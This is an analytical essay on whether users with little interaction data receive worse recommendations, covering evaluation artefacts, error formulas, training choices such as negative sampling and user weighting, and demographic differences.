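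Some data-poor users may be no better off than the baseline. In one of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, a participant with 6 data points has an error of 1.67 when learning alone. Sharing a single model with a participant who has 20 data points reduces this to 1.57, but sharing with one who has 40 raises it to 1.73, because the model then mostly fits the participant with more data. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the problem disappears in their setting if each participant gets a model that uses the mix of everyone's data that is best for that participant. Recommenders are also personalised, but less perfectly, and Xuan and colleagues found that a training choice that helped active users could worsen recommendations for inactive users.

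Where users compete, a data-poor person can end up worse off even if their own recommendations improve. Suppose everyone on a job site used to find suitable vacancies after a week, and the site now tells data-rich members on the first day and data-poor members on the fifth. Data-poor members hear about each job two days sooner, but by then the employer may already have chosen someone else.

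## Whether data-poor users do receive worse recommendations

Several studies find that data-rich users get much better recommendations than data-poor users, but others, including two from October 2026, find that users with short histories get slightly better ones. Much of this conflict seems to come from how researchers test recommenders and which users they leave out. A user's first few interactions appear to improve their recommendations. After about ten interactions, more history often adds little, and heavy users can score lower than light users for other reasons.

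### Results that show a gap

Several later studies build on a 2021 measurement by Li and colleagues, who trained four recommenders on Amazon reviews of beauty products, groceries and health products, and compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else. They ranked test items against a sample of 100 other items. The table gives the results, in percent, for BiasedMF, a form of matrix factorization.

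| Data | F1, data-poor | F1, data-rich | NDCG, data-poor | NDCG, data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 12.77 | 30.68 | 41.00 | 67.79 |
| Grocery | 13.86 | 36.48 | 42.74 | 70.29 |
| Health | 12.13 | 33.06 | 39.01 | 66.55 |

The other three recommenders gave similar results. Across all 12 combinations of recommender and dataset, data-rich users' F1 was 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as data-poor users', and their NDCG was 1.5 to 2.0 times as high.

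*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) used the same 5% cut-off and a random fifth of the interactions as test items. It tested four recommenders, three of which Li and colleagues had not tried, and reported detailed results for the review site Epinions and for Gowalla, the dataset of visits to places. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) added results for LastFM, a music dataset. Each cell below gives NDCG at 10, in percent, for data-poor users and then for data-rich users.

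| Recommender | Epinions | Gowalla | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF | 3.0 / 7.5 | 5.9 / 6.9 | 3.8 / 2.6 |
| WMF | 2.2 / 5.8 | 3.3 / 5.5 | 3.1 / 5.0 |
| NeuMF | 4.3 / 8.4 | 5.4 / 10.6 | 4.2 / 3.9 |
| VAECF | 4.3 / 8.0 | 5.9 / 9.3 | 5.6 / 6.5 |

Data-rich users got better recommendations than data-poor users in every test on Epinions and Gowalla, but on LastFM two of the four recommenders gave them worse ones. Activity varies less among LastFM users. None had 50 or more interactions in the training set, so even the top 5% had only about twice as many as the average user.

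A study of negative sampling by Xuan and colleagues also suggests that the gap depends on how uneven the data is. They divided users into quarters by activity and compared each quarter's NDCG at 20 on the full catalogue. On MovieLens 1M, Amazon Beauty and Book Crossing, the most active quarter scored up to 60% above the average for all users, and the other three quarters scored below it. On Pinterest, where activity is much more even, the four quarters scored almost the same.

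### How much of the gap comes from the number of test items

Li and colleagues do not report how many test items each user had. If every data-poor user in the beauty data had only one, the F1 ceiling described earlier means that perfect lists would have raised their average F1 only from 12.8% to 18.2%. Data-rich users would still have been 12.5 points ahead, so better lists for data-poor users could have closed less than a third of the 17.9-point gap.

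The F1 gap might not reflect any difference in recommendation quality. Suppose a recommender puts 70% of everyone's test items in the top ten. Average F1 is then 12.7% for users with one test item and 32.3% for users with three. Li and colleagues report very similar averages for the beauty data, 12.8% for data-poor users and 30.7% for data-rich users. Three test items is a plausible number for the data-rich group, because most of these users had at least 20 interactions in the training set and the test set was an eighth as large.

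NDCG has no such ceiling, but extra test items still tend to raise it when lists are imperfect. Data-poor users in the beauty data had an average NDCG of 41%. If the system ranked each of a data-rich user's test items no better than it ranked a data-poor user's, a data-rich user with three test items would average at most 3 × 0.41 / 2.13 = 58%, where 2.13 is the value of an ideal list with three hits. With four test items, the maximum would be 64%. Data-rich users averaged 68%, so they probably did get somewhat better rankings, but the real difference may be much smaller than the 27-point gap in NDCG.

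This effect is stronger when the system finds few of the test items. Suppose each test item has a 3% chance of reaching the top ten, with each of the ten places equally likely. A user with seven test items then has an expected NDCG of 2.6%, and a user with 20 has 6.0%. Those numbers of test items are realistic for the two groups on Epinions, where Naghiaei and colleagues found similar scores. The gap they found there could therefore appear even if the system were no better at finding any particular item for data-rich users.

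If quality means the number of useful suggestions per list, it is reasonable to call a list better when it contains more things the user goes on to choose. But by that measure, part of the gap between data-rich and data-poor users reflects how much they use the service rather than how well the system predicts their taste.

Recall is more informative here, because extra test items do not raise a user's expected recall. In the negative-sampling study by Xuan and colleagues, the least active quarter of users also had lower recall. With the simplest training method, the LightGCN recommender found 12.4% of these users' test items on MovieLens 1M, compared with an average of 23.9% for all users. The difference was smaller on Amazon Beauty, at 6.7% against 8.2%, and on Book Crossing, at 4.5% against 4.9%. Of the results that show a gap, these are probably the hardest to attribute to differences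 in the number of test items.

### Results that show the reverse

An earlier study by Xuan and colleagues, *More Is Less* (2023), found a different result across ten datasets and six recommenders. Data-rich users had higher precision, but data-poor users had higher recall. Ranking the test items against a sample of other items instead of the full catalogue widened the difference in recall. As explained earlier, differences in the number of test items could produce this pattern on their own. It is less clear why recall favoured data-poor users in this study but more active users in the later one.

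Ji, Sun and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem in *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* by giving every user one test item, their latest interaction, and ranking all available items. They tested five recommenders on ten years of data from each of four sources: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp business reviews, and Amazon reviews of music and of electronics. They split users into halves by number of training interactions. The less active half had a higher hit rate in 18 of the 20 combinations of recommender and dataset, and a higher NDCG in 17.

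The exceptions all involved SASRec and TiSASRec, two recommenders that use the order of a user's history. For example, both had a higher hit rate for the more active half on the electronics data. The other three recommenders ignore that order, and they always gave the less active half better recommendations.

Ji and colleagues also split users by the time between the test item and the interaction before it. All five recommenders did better for the half with the shorter interval. Recent activity therefore predicted recommendation quality more consistently than the amount of past activity did.

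The MovieLens part of this result needs some caution. In the half with the shorter interval, the average was about 14 seconds, presumably because people rate many films in one sitting. A system that can predict which film someone will rate next in such a session may not be good at choosing a film for them to watch.

Newer recommenders show a similar pattern. *OneChord* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) compares its recommender with an earlier one, SPRINT, on six Amazon datasets, and *RELAY* (2026) reports results for a third recommender on the same data. All three ranked the full catalogue. The table shows how often the item a user chose next was in the top five, averaged over the datasets.

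| Recommender | Up to 5 past interactions | 6 to 10 | 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT | 5.81% | 5.24% | 5.05% |
| OneChord | 6.16% | 5.70% | 5.45% |
| RELAY | 7.05% | 6.47% | 6.46% |

People with the shortest histories had the highest scores with every recommender, but the differences are modest and may be shrinking. NDCG was 15% lower for the longest histories than for the shortest with SPRINT, 10% lower with OneChord and 9% lower with RELAY.

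Other recent work suggests that better models can be especially good at using long histories. *LESSRec* (2026) compares a new recommender with TIGER, a model from 2023, on Amazon video game data. The new recommender improved recall by 23.4% for people with fewer than ten past interactions and by 46.7% for those with 15 to 20. Such improvements could eventually turn a small advantage for data-poor users into a disadvantage, even if everyone's recommendations get better.

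### The same people with shorter histories

Users with long histories differ from users with short ones in ways other than how much data they have. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, researchers can hide part of a user's history and see how the recommendations change.

Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, tested four recommenders on films, beers, artworks and beauty products. They trained each system once, on data from before a chosen date. Then they gave it a random selection of each test user's past interactions and checked whether it could predict the user's first choice after that date. Quality rose as the selection grew, but levelled off after 4 to 12 interactions, depending on the recommender and the dataset. On MovieLens 1M, for example, where the average user has 166 ratings, it levelled off after 4 to 6.

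SASRec generally needed more interactions than the three simpler recommenders before its results levelled off. On Amazon Beauty, it needed 12, while the others needed 4. If a company switches to a recommender of this type, more of its users might therefore count as data-poor, even if recommendations improve overall.

*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found that recommendations kept improving over a longer range of history lengths, using data from a commercial advertising platform. The researchers tested R2Rank, a recommender built on a language model, on 100 cases with 20 past interactions each, and repeatedly cut the histories down to the most recent few. R2Rank got steadily better at ranking the correct item among 20 candidates as it saw more of the history. The test was offline, but the records came from a working platform with over a million items. When the researchers instead compared different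 people with shorter and longer histories in Amazon's musical instrument data, R2Rank's performance was fairly stable.

We would expect that contrast if extra data helps but people with more data are harder to predict. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026), which studies a system that ranks explanations for recommended items, warns that groups with different history lengths also differ in other ways. In experiments that varied the amount of history given to the system, most of the improvement came from the first few recent interactions.

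These experiments are also limited because a heavy user with most of their history hidden differs from a light user, and 95% of the people in the advertising data had more than 20 interactions. The system still benefits from training on many complete histories. The experiments show how much worse a given person's recommendations get with a short history when the model stays the same, but not whether a model trained mainly on heavy users works poorly for light users.

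### Why heavy users can score lower

One explanation is that long histories are partly out of date. Someone who bought baby clothes in 2016 may be buying football boots in 2026, and a recommender that gives both purchases equal weight will misjudge what they want. Ji and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits their results. Long-standing and newer members got about equally good recommendations from SASRec and TiSASRec, which treat recent interactions differently from old ones, while newer members generally did better with the other recommenders. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the recommenders in the 2026 table used at most 20 past interactions per user, and recommendations for users with longer histories still scored slightly lower.

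The way researchers choose test items can hide how much an outdated history worsens recommendations. Naghiaei and colleagues chose theirs at random, so a heavy user's test items usually fell between interactions in the training data. It is easier to guess a film someone watched in March if you know what they watched in February and April. Ji and colleagues tested only the latest interaction, so the system had no later data from the same person. This may be one reason their results were mostly the opposite of those of Naghiaei and colleagues.

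The systems may also learn from other people's later behaviour. Ji and colleagues limited this by testing within a single year and leaving later years out of the training data, but a system could still learn from behaviour later in that year. This could shift the gap in either direction, since the later data might help light users by revealing a new fashion they follow, or heavy users by adding information about the obscure items they choose.

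Another possibility is that heavy users have already consumed the items that are easiest to recommend. A person who has rated 500 films has probably seen most of the famous ones, so their next is likely to be more obscure. In MovieLens 1M, the test films of the least active fifth of users were much more popular than those of the most active fifth. Recommenders find popular items far more easily. Li, Pan and Qi report that OneChord put 8.5% of the test items from the most popular fifth of the catalogue in the top five, but only 2.8% of those from the least popular half. This difference is many times larger than the difference between users with short and long histories.

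If this is the reason for light users' higher scores, the scores may exaggerate how well the system serves them. Recommending a famous film to a newcomer who was going to watch it anyway counts as a success but does little for them. A heavy user may get more from one obscure film they would never have found alone.

How mainstream a user's taste is can matter more than how active they are. Rahmani and colleagues also compared the 20% of LastFM users whose histories contained the most popular items with everyone else. All four recommenders performed better for this mainstream group. NeuMF, for instance, had an average NDCG of 7.2% for them and 3.4% for other users. Yet it performed slightly worse for the most active 5% of users than for the rest.

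Even people with broadly similar tastes may need different amounts of data. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) examined how far researchers could shorten each user's history while keeping 99% of the recommender's performance for that user. On Netflix data, the amount they could cut varied widely among people with histories of similar length. The paper suggests that those with diverse, unusual or fast-changing tastes need more data. Someone with 15 interactions who only watches action films may therefore be easier to serve than someone with 100 who watches a bit of everything.

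### The users whom the studies leave out

If recommendation quality levels off after roughly ten interactions, a study needs to include people with fewer than ten to detect most of the quality lost by having little data. Many studies include few such people or none. Ji and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than ten interactions from the Yelp and electronics data, and MovieLens includes only people with at least 20 ratings. As a result, the less active half of users averaged about 12 interactions on Yelp, ten on electronics and 61 on MovieLens. Most of these people probably had enough data for a recommender to work reasonably well, so the study compared moderate users with heavy ones.

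The Amazon music data is an exception. The less active half of its users averaged only 4.7 interactions but still mostly got more accurate recommendations than the more active half. Either the first few interactions were enough, or differences in taste and recency outweighed the shortage of data.

The studies that found a gap also left out very light users. Xuan and colleagues removed people with fewer than five interactions from the Amazon Beauty data, and Naghiaei and colleagues also set minimums for their datasets. Researchers seldom justify such choices. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov found 65 papers from three years of RecSys, a leading conference on recommenders, that mentioned filtering. None explained its choice of minimum, and only six gave a reason for filtering at all.

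The missing users may make up most of the users on a real service. About 86% of the Tmall users described earlier had fewer than five interactions during the training period. The evidence points more clearly to worse recommendations for people like them. In the cold-start study by Zhang and colleagues, OneRec did worse for new users than for users it had trained on. And when developers of an ad-ranking system added information from the main feed, the change helped people with almost no ad history far more than people with a lot of it, which suggests that the lack of data had been making results worse for the first group.

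### What would decide the question

The evidence indicates that people with only a handful of interactions tend to get worse recommendations than they would if the system had more data about them. It does not show that the most active users usually get the best recommendations. On several datasets they score lower than less active users, and where they score higher, part of the difference comes from having more test items.

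If quality mainly rises over a user's first ten interactions, the important boundary is between people with almost no data and everyone else, rather than between Li and colleagues' well-served 5% and badly served 95%. By that standard, few people on a site like MovieLens would be data-poor, while most people on Tmall would be.

A better test would use a service's complete records, including people with only one or two interactions. Researchers would train the system on everything before a chosen date, then have it rank the full catalogue for each person, with that person's first interaction after the date as the only test item. They would report the hit rate separately for people with one past interaction, two, three and so on, rather than for two large groups. To see whether differences in taste or recency explain the results, they would also compare people whose test items were equally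 popular and who had last used the service equally recently.

The next step would be to cut the histories of heavy users, those with 50 interactions, to ten, five and one, and test the same system on the same items. Suppose the hit rate is 6% for people who have only five interactions and 9% for heavy users with their full histories. If the heavy users' hit rate fell to 6% when their histories were cut to five interactions, the shortage of data would be a good explanation for the gap. If it stayed at 9%, the gap would have another cause, perhaps that heavy users' tastes are easier to predict or that the model fits them better.

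Even this test would miss anyone who never came back after the chosen date, and some of them may have left because the recommendations were bad. It would also count recommending a famous film as equal to recommending one the user might not have found otherwise. A company could address both problems with a live experiment. For a few weeks, it could base recommendations for some consenting heavy users on only their last five interactions, while using the full histories of similar users. It could then compare how often each group returned and how they rated the suggestions.

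## Why less data can mean worse recommendations, and how much of it is avoidable

People with very short histories get worse recommendations partly for statistical reasons, since nobody can estimate a person's taste precisely from two ratings. The rest of the loss in quality comes from decisions developers make when they build and train the system. Developers can hardly have a duty to do the impossible, but users have a much better complaint about a loss that developers could easily have prevented.

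### A worked example

Donahue and Kleinberg derive exact error formulas for a simple version of the problem. They have hospitals and companies in mind, but the participants could also be users of a film service. Suppose each user's true taste for science fiction is a single number. The system has only noisy observations of it, such as ratings that also depend on the user's mood that evening. The noise is the variance of a user's observations around their true taste, set here to 4. The taste variance, set here to 1, measures how much true tastes differ between users. The error is the expected squared difference between the system's estimate and the user's true taste.

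Gita has 2 observations and Hugo has 200. If the system estimates each person's taste from their own observations alone, the error is the noise divided by the number of observations, which is 4/2 = 2.00 for Gita and 4/200 = 0.02 for Hugo.

The system could instead pool all 202 observations and use their average for both people. A user's error is then

noise/N + 2 × taste variance × (n_other/N)²

where N is the total number of observations and n_other is the number that came from the other person. For Gita, this is 4/202 + 2 × (200/202)², or 1.98. The pooled average is 99% Hugo's data, so it mostly describes Hugo. His own error stays at 0.02.

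A better method gives each person their own mixture of the two averages. Gita's own average has an error of 2.00, and Hugo's average, used as a guess about Gita, has an error of 2.02. The two errors are unrelated, so they partly cancel, and weighting the averages equally reduces Gita's error to 1.00. Hugo's best mixture gives almost all the weight to his own average.

With very many users, the system can estimate the population's average taste precisely. The best estimate for Gita then gives one third of the weight to her own data and two thirds to that average, and the error for someone with n observations is 4/(4 + n).

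| Method | Gita's error (2 observations) | Hugo's error (200 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's data alone | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| One shared estimate | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Best personal mixture, two users | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Best personal mixture, very many users | 0.67 | 0.02 |

If a developer uses the shared estimate, Gita's error is about three times as large as it needs to be, and the developer could fix this without increasing Hugo's error. But even with the best mixture, her error is more than thirty times his. With the same observations, the developer could close that gap only by making Hugo's estimate worse.

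This minimum depends on what data the developer has. If a question at sign-up sorted people into groups with a taste variance of only 0.25, Gita's error could fall to 0.22. Developers partly choose which data to collect, so they may have been able to prevent an error that is unavoidable by the time they train the model.

Donahue and Kleinberg also prove limits on the gap. If the largest contributor's number of observations is c times the ratio of noise variance to taste variance, nobody's error can exceed 2c + 1 times that contributor's. Here the variance ratio is 4 and Hugo has 200 observations, so c is 50 and the limit is 101. Gita's error is actually 99 times Hugo's with the shared estimate and 50 times with the two-person mixture. The limit does little for Gita, especially since it rises when Hugo supplies more data. Under exact proportionality, she would have 100 times Hugo's error because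 she has a hundredth of his data. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that personal mixtures never leave the smaller contributor worse off than that. A shared estimate guarantees this only if nobody would do better alone.

The model assumes that heavy and light users' tastes come from the same distribution, that their observations are equally noisy on average, and that tastes do not change, so the person with more data always has the lower error. In some of the real datasets discussed earlier, however, heavy users do not score higher.

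### Few links in a graph

A similar mechanism affects graph neural networks, a family of models that includes the recommender LightGCN. These models represent users and items as points in a network, with a link for each interaction. They build a user's vector by combining the vectors of the linked items, then of other users linked to those items, and so on. A point's degree is its number of links, and researchers use the term "degree bias" for worse performance on points with few links.

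In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers on the problem and found that the papers' explanations often lacked rigorous tests and sometimes contradicted each other. Their own analysis is about classification, such as predicting a paper's topic from the papers it is linked to. They show that the chance of mistaking the right class for a particular wrong one is at most 1/(1 + R), where R is the square of the expected margin between the two classes' scores, divided by the variance of that margin. If R is 9, for example, the chance is at most 10%.

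Points with many links tend to have a higher R because an average over many different neighbours varies less. In the simplest case, a one-layer network that averages over neighbours, the guaranteed minimum of R for a point with n links is proportional to 1/(1 + 1/n). This factor is 0.67 for 2 links, 0.91 for 10 and 0.995 for 200, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten links or so. This resembles the experiments in which recommendations stopped improving after 4 to 12 interactions, although ranking films is a different task from classifying papers.

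More links improve predictions about a point only if its neighbours are informative. In two of the eight networks that Subramonian and colleagues tested, linked points often belonged to different classes, and models did not reliably classify points with many links more accurately. Similarly, a long history of unrelated purchases may be little help in predicting what a customer wants next.

Part of degree bias comes from a formula that developers choose. Many graph networks, including LightGCN, scale each link by the square roots of the degrees (numbers of links) of the two points it joins. Subramonian and colleagues prove that, with this scaling, one training step can change a point's loss (its training error) by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its degree. Other things equal, the limit for a point with 2 links is a tenth of the limit for a point with 200. Plain averaging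 over neighbours does not necessarily slow learning for low-degree points. With enough training, both versions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the slower learning does most harm when developers stop training early.

### One setting for everyone

Developers usually choose when to stop training by checking average recommendation quality on a separate set of interactions. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show that no single stopping point suits everyone. They sorted users by how similar their histories were to other people's. The most mainstream fifth got their best recommendations after about 60 passes through the training data, while the least mainstream fifth needed nearly 300. These groups differ in taste rather than activity, but Pan and colleagues think mainstream users peak sooner because the data contains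 more evidence about tastes like theirs.

The strength of the penalty on large vector entries, λ in the matrix factorization formula given earlier, raises a similar problem. The penalty pulls a user's vector towards zero, and so pulls predictions towards the baseline, much as Gita's best mixture pulls her estimate towards the population average. But the formula adds the penalty once per rating, so relative to the pull from their ratings, it is as strong for someone with 200 ratings as for someone with two.

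In the worked example with very many users, a λ that suits Hugo gives errors of 0.02 for him and 1.92 for Gita, while one that suits Gita gives 0.45 for him and 0.67 for her. This trade-off between data-rich and data-poor users comes entirely from the formula. If the developer adds the penalty once per user instead, a single λ gives both of them their lowest possible errors, 0.02 and 0.67. Real systems estimate item vectors at the same time, so the change would not remove the trade-off as completely.

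The way developers average quality also affects how well they serve light users. On MovieLens 1M, the most active quarter of users supply 64% of interactions and the least active quarter supply 5%. Suppose the test items are split in the same way, and a new setting raises recall by 1 point for the most active quarter, lowers it by 10 points for the least active, and doesn't change it for the rest. Averaged over test items, recall rises by 0.14 points, so the change looks like an improvement. Averaged over users, it falls by more than 2 points. Switching to the user average takes almost no work, so developers have little excuse for harming light users in this way.

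### Whose errors count in training

The same choice arises in training. If the system minimises its total error over all interactions, a user with 400 ratings counts about twelve times as much as a user with 33. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* describes a range of alternatives that give a user with d interactions a weight of d^α. Every interaction counts equally if α is 1, and every user counts equally if α is 0. If α is 0.5, the user with 400 ratings counts about 3.5 times as much as the user with 33.

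Giving each user equal weight did not consistently improve recommendations, though it sounds fairer than giving each interaction equal weight. The study compared these two extremes using matrix factorization and LightGCN. Equal weight per user gave higher average recall on Gowalla with both recommenders, while equal weight per interaction did better with both on a dataset of Amazon book reviews and slightly better on Yelp. With LightGCN, the differences were 2% or less. The main results do not separate light users from heavy ones, so light users may have gained more or less than the average suggests.

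Heavy users' data helps other people, which is one reason to keep some extra weight on them. In another experiment, the researchers trained LightGCN on a random fifth of users, then added users of one type and measured how recommendations changed for the original fifth. Adding active users with a taste for obscure items raised overall recall most on all three datasets. Adding light users with popular tastes often helped least. Each comparison added equal numbers of people, so the active users also brought more interactions. Still, reducing heavy users' weight to stop them dominating the model may make the item vectors less accurate for everyone.

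Developers can also give more weight to users the system serves badly. *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning* (Zhu and Caverlee, 2022) gave more weight to users with unusual histories. On MovieLens 1M, NDCG at 20 rose from 0.209 to 0.232 for the least mainstream fifth of users and fell from 0.483 to 0.476 for the most mainstream fifth. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a similar trade-off. In its experiments, weighting users by how badly the original model served them worked better than weighting them by how unusual their histories were.

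Zhu and Caverlee attribute the trade-off to using one model for everybody. When they adjusted a separate copy of the model for each user, using data from similar people, NDCG rose to 0.255 for the least mainstream fifth and 0.496 for the most mainstream fifth. The gap between these groups was about 0.24 with either method, but only the separate models improved recommendations for both. This matches the worked example, in which a personal mixture helped Gita without harming Hugo. Separate models need more computing power, though, because the system does some extra training each time a user visits.

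### How many rejected items to compare

A recommender learns to score items a user chose above items the user didn't choose, called negatives. Developers also decide how many negatives it compares with each chosen item. Some negatives are misleading because the user may never have seen the item.

Xuan and colleagues varied the number of negatives per chosen item from 1 to 16, using seven ways to select them. More negatives usually improved average quality. The most active quarter of users always gained, and gained most with 16. The least active quarter often gained less, and in several tests on Amazon Beauty and Book Crossing got worse recommendations with any number above 1.

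Xuan and colleagues suggest that a few negatives are enough to learn what can be learned from a short history, and that extra ones mostly add errors. A heavy user's vector rests on more evidence, so a few misleading comparisons do less damage. A theoretical model of the training process supports this explanation. In its estimates for Amazon Beauty, adding negatives lowered the share of useful comparisons for the least active quarter of users but raised it for the other three quarters, up to 16 negatives per chosen item.

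They then set a different number of negatives for each group. For matrix factorization on Amazon Beauty, they used 1 for the least active quarter of users, 2 for the next quarter and 16 for the two most active quarters. The table gives recall at 20, in percent, with group-specific numbers and with 16 negatives for everyone.

| Data and recommender | Least active quarter, 16 for all | Least active quarter, set by group | All users, 16 for all | All users, set by group |
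|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M, matrix factorization | 12.5 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| MovieLens 1M, LightGCN | 12.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| Amazon Beauty, matrix factorization | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Amazon Beauty, LightGCN | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Book Crossing, matrix factorization | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Book Crossing, LightGCN | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Recall rose for the least active quarter and on average in every case, so this loss was avoidable without lowering overall quality. But the gain was small, and on MovieLens the least active quarter still had only about half the average recall. Part of the gain may also come from undoing harm that 16 negatives had caused.

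How the system selected negatives made a much larger difference. With matrix factorization on Amazon Beauty, recall for the least active quarter of users was 4.1% when the system favoured popular items as negatives, and 5.5% when it drew several candidates and kept the one it currently scored highest, which gives it the hardest comparison. The second method was also better on average, so a developer who cared only about overall quality would choose it anyway.

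A change can improve recommendations for the least active users and still increase measured inequality. With LightGCN on Book Crossing, switching from random negatives to the hardest candidates raised recall for the least active quarter of users from 4.5% to 4.9%, but Xuan and colleagues' measure of inequality between the four quarters nearly doubled, from 0.053 to 0.099. A developer who looked only at that measure would have rejected the change.

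### Scarce data or unusual taste

A person can also get bad recommendations because few other users share their taste. In the worked example with very many users, the system's best estimate for someone with two observations is based mostly on the population average. If that person's taste is average, the error is 0.22. If it is two standard deviations away, the error is 2.00, no better than if the system had used only that person's data. For someone with 200 observations, the error is about 0.02 in both cases.

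The example probably understates how much unusual taste harms heavy users, because recommenders often rely on the choices of people with similar histories. The viewer of 400 Estonian documentaries imagined earlier has supplied plenty of data, but nobody else's choices indicate which documentary to recommend next.

To tell the two causes apart, researchers need a measure of unusual taste that does not depend on how active a user is, but several common measures do. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) aimed to help people with unusual tastes but sorted users by the size of the errors in their predicted ratings. Large errors could come from unusual taste, a short record or inconsistent ratings. Its method also requires the model to preserve the distinctive content of each person's written reviews. This reduced errors for the middle 80% of users on all three datasets but increased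 them for the worst-served tenth, who have the strongest claim to help. *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation* (2023) also argues that such work needs to focus more explicitly on how mainstream each user is.

Zhu and Caverlee do measure taste directly, by comparing each user's history with other people's in four ways. With all four, the most mainstream fifth of MovieLens users had more than twice the NDCG of the least mainstream fifth. But at least two of the measures also depend on activity. One is the average Jaccard similarity to other users, which is necessarily low between a short history and a long one. Another is the cosine similarity between a user's history and a list of every film's popularity, which works out as

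√(number of films watched) × average popularity of those films / a constant

Of two people who watch equally popular films, one with 400 ratings scores about 3.5 times as high as one with 33. Heavy users tend to watch less popular films, which offsets some of this, but many of the "mainstream" users may just be active ones. Active users would also have more test items, which tends to raise NDCG.

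Rahmani and colleagues' comparison of mainstream and other LastFM users, described earlier, has the same problem, because the number of popular items in a user's profile depends partly on how many items the profile contains.

The study of active users with obscure tastes avoids this by using the average popularity of a person's items, which does not automatically rise as their history grows. By this measure, about half of light users preferred less popular items. With LightGCN and each user weighted equally, the half of users with less popular tastes had a recall of 20.1% on Gowalla, compared with 18.1% for all users. The two figures were almost equal on Yelp. Recall was lower for people with less popular tastes only on the Amazon book data, at 3.2% against 3.5%.

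Liking unpopular items is thus different from having few similar users. Gowalla records visits to places, and a small café may have few visitors, but many of them may also visit the shop next door. A better measure of unusual taste might count the people who share a user's choices more often than we would expect from the length of their histories. Researchers could then compare people with equally long histories but different tastes, which would complement the experiments that shorten one person's history.

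If unusual taste causes much of the bad service, sorting users by activity will often pick out the wrong people to help. Suppose a newcomer with two interactions and a user with 400 both have rare tastes. The newcomer gets bad recommendations because nothing in the data shows that their taste is rare, and the developer can do little about this without learning more about them. The other user has already provided that evidence. If a shared model doesn't use it but a practical alternative would, the data-rich user has a stronger complaint than the newcomer, because the developer has less excuse for the bad recommendations.

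## Who the data-poor users are, and whether they chose it

Some researchers want better service for data-poor users partly because they think many of these users are old or poor. A luck egalitarian might excuse worse service for people who chose to supply little data. Both arguments depend on facts about the users for which there is little evidence. Where datasets record age and gender, older people and women are somewhat less active than younger people and men, but this gap in activity does not seem to explain why the groups get recommendations of different quality. The datasets do not record income or disability, and interaction counts do not show whether a user chose to supply little data.

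### Are data-poor users older or poorer?

Xuan and colleagues assume that inactive users include many elderly people. They do not measure this, although one of their four datasets, MovieLens 1M, includes users' ages. Fu and colleagues also assume that the poorer customers in their data buy less. They could not check this, because the Amazon reviews they used do not include customers' incomes.

The MovieLens figures only weakly support the claim about age. *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026) reports the average activity of several groups among users with at least 25 interactions.

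| Group | Users | Average interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,538 | 156 |
| Men | 3,998 | 185 |
| Over 45 | 1,277 | 148 |
| Under 45 | 4,259 | 186 |

Users over 45 have 20% fewer interactions than younger users, and women have 16% fewer than men. The most active quarter of MovieLens users have about twelve times as many interactions as the least active quarter. Most of the variation in activity is therefore between people of the same age group and gender.

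Differences in usage between groups can be larger among the lightest users than on average. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) found that users aged 34 or over were about twice as likely as those aged up to 18 to be in the lowest-usage group (24% compared with 11%). But a service that improved recommendations only for its lightest users would still miss about three quarters of its older ones.

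There is even less evidence about income. MovieLens 1M includes postcodes and occupations, so researchers could compare users' activity with average incomes in their neighbourhoods. However, its users had joined by 2000, when far fewer people were online, and later MovieLens datasets leave out demographics. The Last.fm music data includes age, gender and country. Neither source records disability or the quality of users' internet connections.

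These datasets also omit everyone who never joined the service, and researchers often remove the short records of people who left quickly. A blind person who gives up on a film site because it does not work with a screen reader may not appear in the data. The link between disadvantage and data-poverty could therefore be stronger than it appears in these figures.

### Quality by gender, age and country

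*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found that recommendation quality differed between demographic groups in both film and music data. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always. The 2021 study repeated and extended this work. Men got better recommendations than women, and quality declined with age. Recommendations were also better for people from countries with more users in the data, but quality had no consistent relationship with a country's GDP. The strongest predictor of quality was how much a person used the service.

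Belonging to a minority does not always mean getting worse recommendations. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) tested ten recommenders on MovieLens 1M and on Last.fm 1K, a much smaller music dataset. On MovieLens, all ten had a higher NDCG for men, who are the majority. On Last.fm, all ten had a higher NDCG for the smaller gender group, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. For one recommender, the NDCG gap was 0.031 in favour of the larger group on MovieLens and 0.110 in favour of the smaller group on Last.fm. The Last.fm result comes from only 268 people.

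The result can even depend on what the system predicts. On MovieLens, the smaller of two age groups got worse recommendation lists than the larger one, but the systems predicted its ratings more accurately.

The choice of test items also affects which groups score higher. In an ordinary test, most test items are popular, and the largest groups have the most influence on what is popular. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, compared this kind of test with one designed to neutralise the effect of popularity. The ordinary test slightly favoured the dominant groups. With the alternative test, several smaller groups got substantially higher scores than larger ones, especially in the comparison by age. They leave open which test better reflects people's experience.

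### Short records or small groups

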